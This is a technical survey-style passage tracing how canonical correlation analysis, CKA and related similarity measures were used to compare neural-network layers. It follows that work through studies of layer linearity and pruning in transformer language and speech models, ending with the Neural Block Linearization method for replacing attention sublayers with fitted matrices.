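Before 2017, researchers had used CCA to compare simulated with recorded brain activity and to build word vectors from several languages. In 2017 researchers began using it to compare the layers of neural networks, including layers from different networks. Two networks with the same architecture but different random starting weights usually perform about equally well after training, but a given neuron in one need not match the neuron in the same position in the other. CCA can still compare their layers because canonical correlations stay the same under any invertible linear map of either layer, so two layers that hold the same information in different coordinates have correlations of 1.

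### SVCCA

*SVCCA* (Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues, 2017) described each neuron by its outputs on a fixed set of inputs, and each layer by the subspace its neurons span, as in Hotelling's geometry for samples. Its method, singular vector CCA, has three steps.

1. Take the singular value decomposition of each layer's activations and keep the leading directions, enough to explain 99% of the layer's variance.
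2. Run CCA on the directions kept from the two layers.
3. Average the correlations. If $k_1$ and $k_2$ directions remain, the similarity is

$$\bar\rho = \frac{1}{\min(k_1,k_2)}\sum_i \rho_i .$$

An example in the paper's appendix explains the cut-off. Layer A has 50 directions. Layers B and C each have 200, of which 50 match A. The other 150 are noise in B but carry other useful information in C. CCA alone gives the same correlations for A with B as for A with C, although A captures everything useful in B and only a quarter of C. If the noise in B has little variance, the first step removes it.

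Raghu and colleagues trained two image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, and used the method to compare every layer at each stage of training with every layer of the finished network. The layers closest to the input reached their final form first, and the rest followed in order, except for the very top layers. This suggested stopping updates to the lower layers one after another during training, which saved computation and also appeared to improve accuracy on new images.

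Two patterns in the same comparisons matter for transformers. Batch normalization layers, which rescale their inputs, were almost perfectly similar to the layer before them because CCA ignores rescaling. In the network with skip connections, layers were highly similar to earlier ones simply because these connections add a block's input to its output, as the residual stream does in a transformer.

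The researchers also tried compression. In a layer of 512 neurons, the first 25 SVCCA directions gave nearly the same accuracy as the full layer. They shrank several top layers in a row by projecting onto such directions, in one case to 0.35 of their original size, with hardly any loss of accuracy. This made the layers narrower but kept their nonlinear functions.

### Projection weighting

The plain average weights every direction equally, however little of a layer's activity it carries. Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, compared layers during training with the same layers at the end and found that many correlations were still changing long after performance had levelled off. The 100 directions that settled earliest stayed stable for the rest of training, while the 100 least settled quickly lost their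 correlation with later versions of the layer. Morcos and colleagues interpreted the unstable directions as noise that the network does not need. Including them in the average makes two layers look less similar than they are.

Their remedy, projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA), replaces the average with a weighted one:

$$\sum_i \alpha_i\,\rho_i, \qquad \alpha_i = \frac{\tilde\alpha_i}{\sum_k \tilde\alpha_k}, \qquad \tilde\alpha_i = \sum_j \lvert\langle h_i, z_j\rangle\rvert .$$

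Here $z_j$ is the vector of neuron $j$'s outputs over the data, and $h_i$ is the layer's $i$-th canonical variate, scaled to length one. The weight is large if the variate accounts for much of the neurons' outputs. The weights come from only one of the two layers, so swapping the layers can change the result.

Morcos and colleagues tested this on two artificial layers, each with 200 neurons and 2,000 data points. The layers shared between 20 and 199 dimensions of signal, and the remaining dimensions were weak, independent noise. As the share of signal fell, the plain average fell with it, while the weighted average changed much less. SVCCA was between the two.

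The weighted average is closely related to explained variance. Kornblith and colleagues proved a year later that squaring both the inner products and the correlations in the formula gives exactly the $R^2$ for using the other layer to predict the layer that supplies the weights. This $R^2$ is Stewart and Love's 1968 redundancy index, so projection-weighted CCA differs from that index only in lacking the squares.

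### The objection to invariance

Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, objected to CCA's invariance to invertible linear maps, which had made it attractive. Part of their objection is a theorem about small samples. Suppose two layers have the same number of neurons, at least as many as there are examples, and their activations have the highest possible rank. Some invertible matrix then turns one layer's activations into the other's, so any index with this invariance must give both layers the same score, however much their activations differ. CCA's spurious correlations of 1 are one instance of this. The theorem matters in practice because layers in image networks often have more neurons than there are training examples.

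Statisticians had partly addressed this by reducing each set to its leading principal components before running CCA. *Canonical correlation analysis of high-dimensional data with very small sample support* (2016) jointly chooses the number of components and the number of correlated signals when there are fewer samples than variables. SVCCA also reduces the data first, but its 99% rule does not adjust for sample size.

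The other part of the objection is that the scale of a direction carries information. Gradient descent learns fastest along the directions in which the inputs vary most, so rescaling the inputs changes what a network learns. Kornblith and colleagues also found that networks trained from different starting weights have similar large principal components. A fully invariant index gives two networks the same score whether they agree only in their largest components or only in their smallest. Kornblith and colleagues argued that an index should ignore rotations and uniform rescaling, but not every invertible map.

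Their alternative is centered kernel alignment (CKA). It starts by measuring how similar each pair of examples is within one layer, using the dot product of their centred activation vectors. The result is a table with one row and one column per example. CKA does the same for the other layer and measures how well the two tables agree. In the linear version, this comes down to

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\lVert C_{YX}\rVert_F^2}{\lVert C_{XX}\rVert_F\,\lVert C_{YY}\rVert_F},$$

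where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The value lies between 0 and 1, and computing it requires no matrix inverse.

The paper shows how this relates to CCA and regression. Let $u_i$ and $v_j$ be the normalized principal components of $X$ and $Y$ over the data, with variances $\lambda_i$ and $\mu_j$, and let both sets have $d$ variables. The three measures then differ only in how they weight the overlaps between components:

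$$\frac{1}{d}\sum_i \rho_i^2 = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i,j}\langle u_i,v_j\rangle^2, \qquad R^2 = \frac{\sum_{i,j}\mu_j\langle u_i,v_j\rangle^2}{\sum_j \mu_j}, \qquad \mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{i,j}\lambda_i\,\mu_j\langle u_i,v_j\rangle^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j\mu_j^2}} .$$

CCA gives every pair of components the same weight. Regression weights them by the variance of the output, and CKA weights them by the variances in both representations.

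### The layer-matching test

Kornblith and colleagues tested the measures on ten 10-layer convolutional networks with identical architectures, trained on CIFAR-10 from different starting weights. For each layer of one network, they looked for the most similar layer in another and counted how often it was the corresponding one. They left out the final layer, so guessing among the remaining nine would be right about 11% of the time.

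They repeated the test on ten transformer encoders, each with 12 sublayers, trained to translate English into German. They used 75,804 tokens and took activations at several points within each sublayer. The percentages of correct matches were as follows.

| Measure | Convolutional layers | Transformer updates | Transformer residual outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCA, average $\rho$ | 1.4 | 94.9 | 90.9 |
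| CCA, average $\rho^2$ | 10.6 | 95.3 | 95.2 |
| SVCCA, average $\rho$ | 9.9 | 89.5 | 75.9 |
| Projection-weighted CCA | 11.1 | 96.1 | 87.0 |
| Linear regression, $R^2$ | 45.4 | 76.0 | 36.9 |
| Linear CKA | 99.3 | 86.0 | 73.6 |

The results in the first column supported CKA, but the ranking is nearly reversed for the transformers, where all the CCA measures beat linear CKA. The paper does not isolate the cause. One likely factor is that transformer layers all have the same width and the sample contained many tokens, so the small-sample problem was much milder. CCA's well-known failure was therefore on image networks, and it is weak evidence about whether CCA works on transformers.

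A later test, in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (Ding, Denain and Steinhardt, 2021), was less favourable. It compared copies of BERT, a language model trained to fill in hidden words, that differed only in their random seeds. Projection-weighted CCA placed the two versions of layer 7 further apart than layer 7 was from any other layer of its own network. CKA did better, separating the other network's layer 7 from layers 4 and 10 of the same network. These findings are compatible with the matching results in the table, because a layer can be closer to its counterpart in the other network than to any other layer in that network, even if all distances between networks are large.

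### When the two sets are a layer's input and output

Measuring linear redundancy involves only one network and tests whether a linear map can produce a layer's output from its input. This removes part of the objection, because a replacement matrix can absorb any invertible linear change of the input. A measure of redundancy should therefore ignore such changes, as $R^2$ does. If all canonical correlations equal 1, the layer is exactly linear on the data, whatever the scale of its output.

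A variation on the two-variable example shows that CKA is a poor measure for this purpose. The inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ are again independent, with variances 100 and 1. The values come from the formulas above, with the projection weights taken from the output and the SVCCA cut-off applied to variance.

| Output | Average $\rho$ | SVCCA | Projection-weighted | CKA | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
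| $y_1=x_1+e_1$, $y_2=x_2+e_2$ | 0.85 | 0.995 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| The same, with $y_2$ multiplied by 100 | 0.85 | 0 | 0.73 | 0.01 | 0.50 |
| $y_1=x_1$, $y_2=100\,x_2$ | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.02 | 1 |

The layer in the last row is exactly linear, so a matrix could replace it without error. Its CKA is only 0.02 because it amplifies a direction in which the input varies little. SVCCA scores even lower because its cut-off keeps only $x_1$ from the input and only $y_2$ from the output, which are unrelated. Dropping low-variance directions before the fit is therefore risky, because a layer may depend on them.

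The small-sample problem remains, but researchers can usually solve it by running more text through the model. Equal weighting is harder to justify, because the average correlation is the same in the first two rows even though $R^2$ halves. The CCA score of Erdogan and colleagues is also unweighted, so it has the problem that projection weighting was meant to fix.

Weighting by variance also has a drawback. Many weak directions together can carry information a task needs, and a measure dominated by the largest variances will miss their loss. Ding and colleagues showed this by deleting the principal components of BERT's last layer, starting with the smallest, and training a simple classifier to recognize sentiment from what was left. They counted a change as detectable once it exceeded the typical difference between two random seeds. CKA did not reach that point until 97% of the components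 were gone, by which time the classifier's accuracy had dropped from 80% to 63%, where guessing would give 50%. Projection-weighted CCA reached it at about 55%, with accuracy at 75%. The orthogonal Procrustes distance, an older measure, performed best overall. It is the difference that remains after rotating one set of activations to match the other as closely as possible. Because it allows only rotations, it would not suit a test of linear redundancy.

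### How token vectors change between layers

During this debate, Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019) used projection-weighted CCA to study transformers. *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer* asked how the training task affects the way a token's vector changes across layers. They trained six-layer transformers with $d = 512$ to translate, to predict the next word, or to restore words that had been hidden or replaced, using the same data and starting weights for all three tasks. They compared layers on more than 100,000 tokens from 5,000 sentences.

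Models trained on different tasks differed much more than models trained on the same task from different starting weights. In the translation model, the distance between consecutive layers shrank steadily from bottom to top, but in the other two models it did not. Voita and colleagues explained this by saying that these models must discard information about the input and build up a prediction. A separate estimate, based on mutual information, supported this explanation for the word-restoring model, where information about the input token's identity decreased through the lower layers and rose again in the top two.

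The amount of change also depended on the word. In the translation model, frequent tokens changed more than rare ones at every layer. In the next-word model this difference faded towards the top layers, and in the word-restoring model rare tokens changed more when the model rebuilt their identity. To measure influence, the researchers stopped other tokens from attending to a chosen token at one layer and recorded how much the others' vectors changed. Rare tokens generally had more influence than frequent ones. In the translation and next-word models their influence was extreme at some layers, but this disappeared when the researchers randomly replaced 10% of input tokens during training, which suggests that it came from overfitting.

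In this study, a layer's output counts as changed only to the extent that a linear map from the token's own earlier vector cannot reproduce it. A layer that rotated every vector by ninety degrees would therefore have a distance of zero from the layer before it. The measure also compares whole layer outputs, including the residual stream, which makes neighbouring layers more similar.

### The top layers of a speech model

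Pasad, Chou and Livescu (2021), in *Layer-wise Analysis of a Self-supervised Speech Representation Model*, studied wav2vec 2.0, which learns from recordings without transcripts. A convolutional network turns the sound into a sequence of feature vectors, which 12 or 24 transformer layers then process. During training, the model learns to distinguish the true content of a hidden stretch of sound from wrong alternatives.

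The researchers used projection-weighted CCA to compare each transformer layer with the convolutional features at the bottom, using about 150,000 short slices of audio. They averaged the two possible weightings and repeated the analysis on four samples, and the values typically varied by less than 0.02 between samples. The similarity to the input features fell through the lower layers and then rose again, as if the upper layers were reconstructing the input. The last two layers often broke this pattern, but not when the researchers hid parts of the input and looked only at those parts, as in training.

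After others had fine-tuned the model to transcribe speech, its upper layers no longer became more similar to the input, and fine-tuning had changed them more than the lower layers. Pasad and colleagues concluded that the top layers serve the original training task and may be a bad starting point for transcription. They tested this on the 12-layer model by resetting the top one to three layers to random weights before fine-tuning. The word error rates on clean recordings were as follows.

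| Transcribed speech for fine-tuning | Top layers reset | Standard fine-tuning | With reset layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 3 | 49.0% | 44.1% |
| 1 hour | 1 | 20.3% | 19.8% |
| 10 hours | 1 | 11.3% | 10.9% |

With ten minutes of data, random weights were clearly better than the trained ones, and with more data they were slightly better. Transcription therefore did not need the trained weights in these layers. The correlations alone could not have shown this, because they measured similarity to the model's first features, many layers below, and did not test whether a matrix could reproduce what each top layer did to its own input.

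### What later speech research used

Researchers continued to use projection-weighted CCA to study what speech models encode. *Comparative layer-wise analysis of self-supervised speech models* (2022) applied it to several models, correlating their layers with acoustic features and with labels for speech sounds and words. *An Empirical Analysis of Speech Self-Supervised Learning at Multiple Resolutions* (2024) used it in a similar way, on samples of 7,000 words or speech sounds.

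Research on removing layers mostly turned to other measures. According to *Does the VGGT Family Need All Its Layers?* (2026), the papers on two pruning methods, LaCo and ReplaceMe, compared cosine similarity with alternatives including CKA and CCA, and preferred cosine similarity. For robot-control models, *Finetuning Vision-Language-Action Models Requires Fewer Layers Than You Think* (2026) used CKA between neighbouring layers to find candidates for removal. It then tested the candidates by removing layers and fine-tuning, because high similarity does not guarantee that removal is safe.

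Dorszewski, Jacobsen and colleagues (2025), in *How Redundant Is the Transformer Stack in Speech Representation Models?*, studied wav2vec 2.0 and a similar model, WavLM, with cosine similarity, CKA and a count of shared nearest neighbours. All three measures showed two groups of similar layers, a long one followed by the last four or five layers. They could remove 25% to 42% of the layers without retraining and keep 95% of the original accuracy, choosing the blocks with the lowest Block Influence or a version of it based on nearest neighbours. Removing either group completely made accuracy collapse. The task, recognizing 35 spoken command words, is much easier than transcribing speech, but a linear classifier without any transformer layers still reached only 79%, compared with 97% to 99% for the full models.

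Moumen, Sun and Woodland (2026), in *Measuring the Redundancy of Decoder Layers in SpeechLLMs*, used the angle between the vectors entering and leaving a run of layers. They studied language models that receive speech through a separate encoder, and counted how many layers they could remove, with some retraining, before the word error rate rose by more than a quarter. For Qwen2.5-7B the limit was 28.6% of the layers. Fine-tuning the language model on speech made the vectors before and after the removed layers more similar (the average angular distance fell from 0.35 to 0.32), but the share of layers they could remove fell to 17.9%.

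## The finding that transformer layers are nearly linear or removable (2023 and 2024)

The speech studies that removed layers took their scores from research on text models in 2023 and 2024. Some researchers simplified these models by replacing one or more layers with a matrix fitted to approximate them. Others deleted the layers whose output pointed in almost the same direction as their input.

### Matrices in place of layers

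Yom Din, Karidi and colleagues (2023), in *Jump to Conclusions*, wanted to read off what a language model would predict if it stopped partway through its layers. The usual method was to take a vector from a middle layer and feed it straight into the final step, which turns vectors into word probabilities. That works only if all layers use the same coordinates. Yom Din and colleagues instead fitted a matrix that maps a token's vector after block $\ell$ to its vector after a later block $\ell'$:

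$$A_{\ell',\ell} = \arg\min_A \sum_s \big\lVert A\,h^{\ell}_s - h^{\ell'}_s \big\rVert^2 .$$

They used a GPT-2 with 48 blocks and a BERT with 24. They fitted the matrices on 9,000 Wikipedia sentences and tested them on 3,000 others, using one random position per sentence. To measure the fit, they computed an $r^2$ for each component of the output vector and took the average. This average weights every component equally, whatever its variance, as the redundancy index does for standardized test scores.

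Throughout both networks, the matrices fitted later layers better than copying the vector forward unchanged. The gap was larger in BERT, where copying failed between most pairs of layers. BERT's blocks changed their inputs a great deal, but a matrix could reproduce part of the change.

The better fit also led to better predictions. Applied to the early layers of GPT-2, the matrix gave the same top word as the full model in 28% to 45% of cases. Yom Din and colleagues also let a 24-block GPT-2 stop once its confidence in a prediction was high enough. At 95% agreement with the full model, it skipped an average of 3.3 blocks with the matrices and 1.4 without them.

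In another experiment, they ran some blocks normally and used matrices to skip the others. To decide which blocks to skip, they multiplied the $r^2$ values of the matrices in each combination and chose the combination with the highest product. This worked well when they kept up to about half of the blocks. When they kept more, other combinations predicted better, so the quality of the linear fit was an imperfect guide to which blocks to replace.

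Yom Din and colleagues then replaced single sublayers in the 24-block GPT-2. For attention, they fitted a matrix from the normalized input to the update and added the result to the stream:

$$h \;\mapsto\; h + A\,\mathrm{norm}(h).$$

They replaced every attention sublayer after a chosen block with a matrix, so tokens could exchange no information from there on. In separate runs, they replaced the feed-forward sublayers or the normalization steps instead. From about the seventh block, all three versions did better than replacing the whole remaining network with one matrix, and replacing attention did the least harm. One explanation they offered is that tokens have mostly finished gathering context in the early layers. Another is that replacing the feed-forward or normalization steps with matrices gradually distorts the inputs to the remaining attention sublayers. However, the test texts were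 single sentences, which give late attention sublayers little distant context to use.

### A linearity score of 0.99

Razzhigaev and colleagues measured linearity between successive blocks in GPT, LLaMA, OPT, BLOOM and other models that generate text. Let $X$ and $Y$ contain the centred vectors before and after a block, with one row per token. Their linearity score is

$$1 - \min_A \left\lVert \frac{X}{\lVert X\rVert_F}A - \frac{Y}{\lVert Y\rVert_F} \right\rVert_F^2 .$$

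They introduced it as a generalization of Procrustes similarity. Allowing every matrix, not just rotations, turns it into explained variance. Dividing $X$ by its norm does not affect the minimum, because $A$ can absorb the factor, and taking the norm of $Y$ outside gives

$$1 - \frac{\min_A \lVert XA - Y\rVert_F^2}{\lVert Y\rVert_F^2} = R^2 .$$

The numerator is the squared error of the best linear predictor, summed over tokens. The denominator is the total variance of the output times the number of tokens. Since both sets are centred, the predictor needs no constant term.

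The linearity scores were close to 1 in every model, and the paper's headline figure is 0.99. But $Y$ is the residual output, which includes the block's input. When Razzhigaev and colleagues subtracted that input and scored only what each block had added, linearity fell sharply. They pointed out that the added vectors are short compared with the residual stream.

The size of this effect follows from the fact that the squared error is the same for the update and the residual output. If $s$ is the variance of the update divided by the variance of the residual output, then

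$$1 - R^2_{\text{residual output}} = s\,\big(1 - R^2_{\text{update}}\big).$$

With $s = 0.02$, a linearity score of 0.99 means a matrix explains only half of the update's variance. An update with no linear part would still score 0.98.

The paper reports two trends in the average linearity score, using a different formula for each. During pretraining, the score fell in every examined model with published checkpoints. This score includes the residual path, so it can fall because updates grow relative to the stream, even if they become no less linear. The result therefore does not establish that pretraining makes the updates themselves less linear. During fine-tuning on specific tasks, the score, which here excludes the residual path, rose in all 28 combinations of model and task, by between 0.004 and 0.382.

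Razzhigaev and colleagues separated linearity from similarity more clearly in a training experiment. They trained small models with 150 million and 650 million parameters and added a penalty that pushed the cosine similarity between successive layers towards 1. The layers' linearity scores fell. The researchers suggested that the models compensated for the smaller changes between layers by making those changes more nonlinear. The average score on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, rose from 43.3 to 46.1 for the larger model and from 41.1 to 42.8 for the smaller one.

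They also used linearity to choose which blocks to prune. Deleting a few of the most linear blocks did limited damage, and perplexity rose less when they replaced the deleted blocks with fitted matrices and trained these to imitate the originals. The extra training makes it hard to say how much of the benefit came from the linear fit. An average score can also hide rare failures, since in some layers of OPT-1.3B a few tokens had much larger errors than the rest.

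### Deleting whole blocks

Men and colleagues deleted blocks without replacing them. They computed Block Influence, their cosine-based score, on text from books and removed the blocks with the lowest values. This removed 9 of the 32 blocks in Llama-2-7B (numbers 21 to 29, counting from zero) and 10 of the 40 in Llama-2-13B (numbers 26 to 35). In both models, the removed blocks were consecutive and in the later part of the network, but did not include the last few.

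| Benchmark | 7B, intact | 7B, pruned | 13B, intact | 13B, pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 45.4 | 44.0 | 55.0 | 54.7 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a continuation) | 71.3 | 53.0 | 74.8 | 66.6 |
| BoolQ (yes/no questions on a text) | 71.6 | 74.7 | 82.4 | 62.5 |
| XSum (writing a summary) | 19.4 | 0.7 | 23.5 | 17.6 |
| Average of 13 benchmarks | 47.8 | 41.2 | 55.1 | 50.5 |

The paper's introduction gives 52.2 instead of 54.7 for the pruned 13B model on MMLU. By either figure, removing a quarter of the blocks had little effect on exam performance, while the smaller model almost lost the ability to write summaries. In a version of Llama-2-7B with lower-precision weights, removing nine blocks changed MMLU only from 43.2 to 43.4 but raised perplexity from 8.0 to 40.8, so whether those blocks were dispensable depends on the measure used.

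Men and colleagues traced the high similarity in deep layers to pre-normalization, the design in which each sublayer normalizes its input but adds its update to the unnormalized stream. The updates stay about the same size while the stream grows. In a simplified version of the argument, each sublayer adds a vector of length 1 at right angles to the stream. After $L$ additions the stream has length $\sqrt{L}$, and the cosine similarity across the next sublayer is

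$$\sqrt{\frac{L}{L+1}} .$$

The cosine similarity is 0.71 after one addition and 0.99 after sixty. The paper's mathematical argument covers only models with random weights, but the researchers also observed high similarity in trained models. *Void in Language Models* (2025) describes a related explanation, the Curse of Depth, in which the variance of the stream can grow exponentially with depth. The derivative of a deep block then approaches the identity matrix, so a small change in the block's input passes through almost unchanged. A large stream with small additions produces both high cosine similarity and linearity scores near 0.99.

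Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, scored runs of consecutive blocks instead of individual ones. For a run of $n$ blocks starting at $\ell$, they used the angular distance at the last token of each text:

$$d = \frac{1}{\pi}\arccos\frac{x^{(\ell)}\cdot x^{(\ell+n)}}{\lVert x^{(\ell)}\rVert\,\lVert x^{(\ell+n)}\rVert} .$$

The distance is 0 for vectors that point the same way and 0.5 for vectors at right angles. The researchers chose the last token because it is the only one whose vector can depend on the whole text. They deleted the run of blocks with the smallest distance and fed its input directly into the next block. Then they usually "healed" the model by fine-tuning it briefly on web text.

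Accuracy on MMLU stayed almost flat as more blocks were removed, then dropped suddenly to the 25% expected from guessing. The drop came after removing 45% to 55% of the blocks in Llama-2 models, about 35% in Mistral-7B, 25% in Phi-2 and 20% in the Qwen models. After healing, the error in predicting the next token rose slowly and steadily, with no jump where MMLU accuracy collapsed.

Gromov and colleagues tested Llama-2-70B on other tasks to find out which abilities the deep blocks supported. Accuracy on HellaSwag and on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, fell with any amount of pruning. Accuracy on MMLU stayed robust to pruning even when the model had to write out its reasoning first, so the length of the answers did not explain the difference. They took this as initial evidence that deep blocks matter more for reasoning than for stored knowledge.

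They also tried deleting the deepest blocks except the last one, without measuring similarity. Accuracy and next-token prediction quickly deteriorated without healing, but after healing the results were close to those of the angular method. The similarity score mattered much less once fine-tuning could repair the mismatch at the cut, so a healed model is weak evidence about what the deleted blocks did.

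*Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) studied how skipping one layer affects the layers after it. Computations in the second half of the network depended very little on one another, yet nearly all layers contributed to the prediction of the current token. Deleting a late block can therefore leave the blocks after it largely unaffected, even though its own contribution is lost.

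### Why attention was easier to remove

He, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *What Matters in Transformers?*, scored attention and feed-forward sublayers separately. Their method, LLM-Drop, gives each sublayer the score

$$S = 1 - \cos\big(x,\; x + f(x)\big).$$

LLM-Drop computes all scores once and deletes the lowest-scoring sublayers without retraining. The table shows average results on eight benchmarks, with speed relative to the intact model in brackets.

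| Removed | Llama-2-13B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 68.2 | 70.3 |
| 8 whole blocks | 60.7 (1.24×) | 58.6 (1.32×) |
| 8 feed-forward sublayers | 61.9 (1.08×) | 53.4 (1.06×) |
| 8 attention sublayers | 68.1 (1.13×) | 69.8 (1.23×) |

Eight blocks contain sixteen sublayers, so removing eight blocks is more fairly compared with removing sixteen attention sublayers. Llama-2-13B without sixteen attention sublayers had an average score of 66.1 and ran 1.29 times as fast as the full model, both better than the results for removing eight blocks. Removing attention saves less memory for weights, because feed-forward sublayers hold most of a model's parameters, but it also shrinks the key-value cache. Removing half of Llama-2-13B's attention sublayers reduced the cache from 52 gigabytes to 26 in a test that processed 32 texts at once.

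Most of the performance lost by removing a block comes from removing its feed-forward sublayer. In Llama-2-13B, deleting eight feed-forward sublayers lowered performance by 6.3 points on average, nearly as much as the 7.5 points for deleting eight blocks. The method ranks blocks and sublayers separately, so the eight feed-forward sublayers need not belong to the eight blocks. This may be why deleting them hurt Mistral-7B more than deleting whole blocks. When He and colleagues ranked attention and feed-forward sublayers together, the method selected about 14 attention sublayers in Mistral-7B and 18 in Llama-2-13B before any feed-forward sublayer.

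Larger models tolerated more deletion. Llama-2-70B averaged 73.9 intact, 73.8 without 32 of its 80 attention sublayers, and 71.5 without 40. Llama-3-8B's average on four benchmarks fell from 67.6 intact to 65.8 without 12 of its 32 attention sublayers and 55.4 without 16. Removing 16 also lowered its MMLU score from 65.5 to 38.2.

He and colleagues also scored checkpoints of MAP-Neo-7B from different stages of training. Attention had the lowest scores throughout, while the scores of feed-forward sublayers and whole blocks gradually rose. The journal version, *Uncovering the Redundancy in Transformers via a Unified Study of Layer Dropping* (2026), reports that attention is redundant even in models with random weights. It names three factors that limit attention's updates: attention weights concentrate on a few tokens, token vectors become too similar, and attention outputs are small. Deleting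 feed-forward sublayers, by contrast, severely impairs a model's ability to tell tokens apart.

Similarity between token vectors can also make an attention head easier to replace with a linear map. If the vectors that the head averages are all nearly equal, their average hardly depends on the attention weights. The nonlinear part of the computation then has little effect, and the head's output is close to a fixed matrix applied to the current token's vector.

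Other studies of Llama-2 reached similar results with different selection methods. *Attention Is All You Need But You Don't Need All Of It* (2024) removed a third of the attention sublayers from the 13B model, starting with the last, and reported an 18% speedup with a 1.8% drop in average performance. *BlockPruner* (2024) found that pruning only attention sublayers hurt performance less than pruning only feed-forward sublayers up to a pruning ratio of 17%, beyond which performance fell sharply.

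### Tasks that still needed attention

For all eight benchmarks in the LLM-Drop tables, the model chooses among given answers or classifies a text. *Attend First, Consolidate Later* (2024) skipped attention in the top layers on four datasets. Models were often surprisingly robust on capital-city questions, reading comprehension and news articles, but performance dropped to chance in all cases on arithmetic exercises, where every token of the problem matters.

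Two later studies qualify the finding further. *Making Large Language Models Efficient Dense Retrievers* (2025) pruned E5-Mistral, a language model adapted to turn texts into vectors for search. Removing 16 attention sublayers brought retrieval scores close to zero on several datasets, while removing 16 feed-forward sublayers left them moderate on many. *SkipGPT* (2025) trained a component that decides for each token which sublayers of Llama-2-13B to run. The component skipped attention more often than feed-forward sublayers overall, but as the context grew, tokens needed more attention and less feed-forward computation.

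*Does the VGGT Family Need All Its Layers?* cites a 2026 study of Llama and Qwen models in which the layers that looked redundant changed substantially with the calibration objective. The paper treats this as a challenge to the idea that redundancy is a fixed property of a trained network.

### What was unsettled at the end of 2024

Cosine and angular scores measure how far a layer turns its input, but not how much of that change a matrix could reproduce. The linearity score measures this only when it leaves out the residual path, and the headline figure of 0.99 includes it. To see why the difference matters, write the update as its best linear prediction plus an error:

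$$f(x) = Wx + b + e .$$

Because the error averages zero and is uncorrelated with every component of the input, the mean squared lengths add up:

$$\mathbb{E}\lVert f(x)\rVert^2 = \mathbb{E}\lVert Wx+b\rVert^2 + \mathbb{E}\lVert e\rVert^2 .$$

Deleting a sublayer loses both terms on the right, while replacing it with the matrix loses only the second. Two artificial sublayers illustrate the effect on the scores. Their inputs and updates average zero, and the updates are orthogonal to the inputs. The first sublayer adds a vector half as long as the input, and a linear function of the input explains 95% of that vector's variance. The second adds a vector a tenth as long as the input, with no linear part.

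| | Large, mostly linear update | Small, nonlinear update |
|---|---|---|
| LLM-Drop score, $1-\cos$ | 0.106 | 0.005 |
| Linearity score with the residual path | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| $R^2$ of the update | 0.95 | 0 |
| Squared error after deletion, relative to the input | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| Squared error after linear replacement, relative to the input | 0.0125 | 0.01 |

LLM-Drop would delete the second sublayer long before the first, which is sensible if deletion is the only option. But if a matrix replaces the first, the error is almost as small as for the second. The linearity score with the residual path included does not distinguish the two sublayers, because it mixes the size of an update with its linearity. The $R^2$ of the update shows that the first is linear, but not how small the second update is. Squared error is also only a proxy for lost performance.

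By the end of 2024, researchers had separately tried most parts of the method that Erdogan and colleagues would publish in 2025. Yom Din and colleagues had fitted matrices to attention updates, but replaced every attention sublayer after a given block instead of ranking the sublayers. Razzhigaev and colleagues had ranked whole blocks by linearity, and He and colleagues had ranked attention sublayers by cosine similarity and deleted them. Erdogan and colleagues combined ranking with linear replacement for attention sublayers and used LLM-Drop as a baseline.

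## Ranking attention layers by canonical correlation: Neural Block Linearization (2025)

Erdogan and colleagues presented Neural Block Linearization (NBL) at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2025. The method replaces each of $m$ attention sublayers in a language model with a matrix, where the user chooses $m$. It uses canonical correlations to select the sublayers and a formula to compute the matrices, so it needs no gradient-based training, either during the replacement or afterwards to repair the model.

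The setting comes from signal processing, where engineers use recordings of a communication channel's input and output to work out what the channel does to a signal. Their standard tool is the linear minimum mean squared error (LMMSE) estimator, another name for the best linear predictor $Wx + b$.

### The procedure

1. Run the calibration text through the intact model. At every token, record the vector $x$ that enters each attention sublayer and the vector $y$ that leaves it. Erdogan and colleagues used 256 samples from C4.
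2. For each sublayer, stack the records into two tables with one row per token. With $s$ samples of $t$ tokens, each table has $s \cdot t$ rows.
3. Estimate the means and the covariance matrices $C_{XX}$, $C_{YY}$ and $C_{YX}$.
4. Form the whitened matrix $M = C_{YY}^{-1/2}\, C_{YX}\, C_{XX}^{-1/2}$, take its singular values $\rho_i$ and compute the CCA score, $\sum_i (1-\rho_i^2)$.
5. Sort the sublayers by score and pick the $m$ lowest.
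6. Replace each of these with the matrix $W = C_{YX}\, C_{XX}^{-1}$ and the bias $b = \mu_y - W\mu_x$.

The order of the factors in step 4 follows the paper's appendix, because the formula in the main text has the cross-covariance transposed.

Stacking the tokens discards their order, so shuffling the rows while keeping each input paired with its output gives the same scores and matrices.

The residual path stays in place, so a replaced sublayer turns $x$ into $x + Wx + b$. For a model with $d = 4096$, $W$ has about 16.8 million entries.

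Sorting 32 scores avoids a search through millions of combinations, but it is an approximation. Each score describes one sublayer in the intact model, so the scores miss cases where two sublayers can each compensate for the loss of the other and only losing both does harm. The matrices are also fitted on the intact model, so once an early sublayer has been replaced, the later ones receive slightly different vectors from those used to fit their matrices.

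### Cost

Erdogan and colleagues give the cost per sublayer as

$$O\big(d^3 + s\,t\,d^2\big).$$

The first term covers the matrix inversions and the singular value decomposition, and the second covers building the covariance matrices from the tokens. If each of the 256 samples has 2,048 tokens and $d = 4096$, the second term is 128 times the first, although decompositions need more operations than the formula suggests. The researchers used two A100 GPUs to time the calculation on random matrices.

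| Model | $d$ | Layers | Time per layer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4,096 | 32 | 26 seconds | 14 minutes |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 8,192 | 80 | 79 seconds | 1.75 hours |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 16,384 | 126 | 372 seconds | 13 hours |

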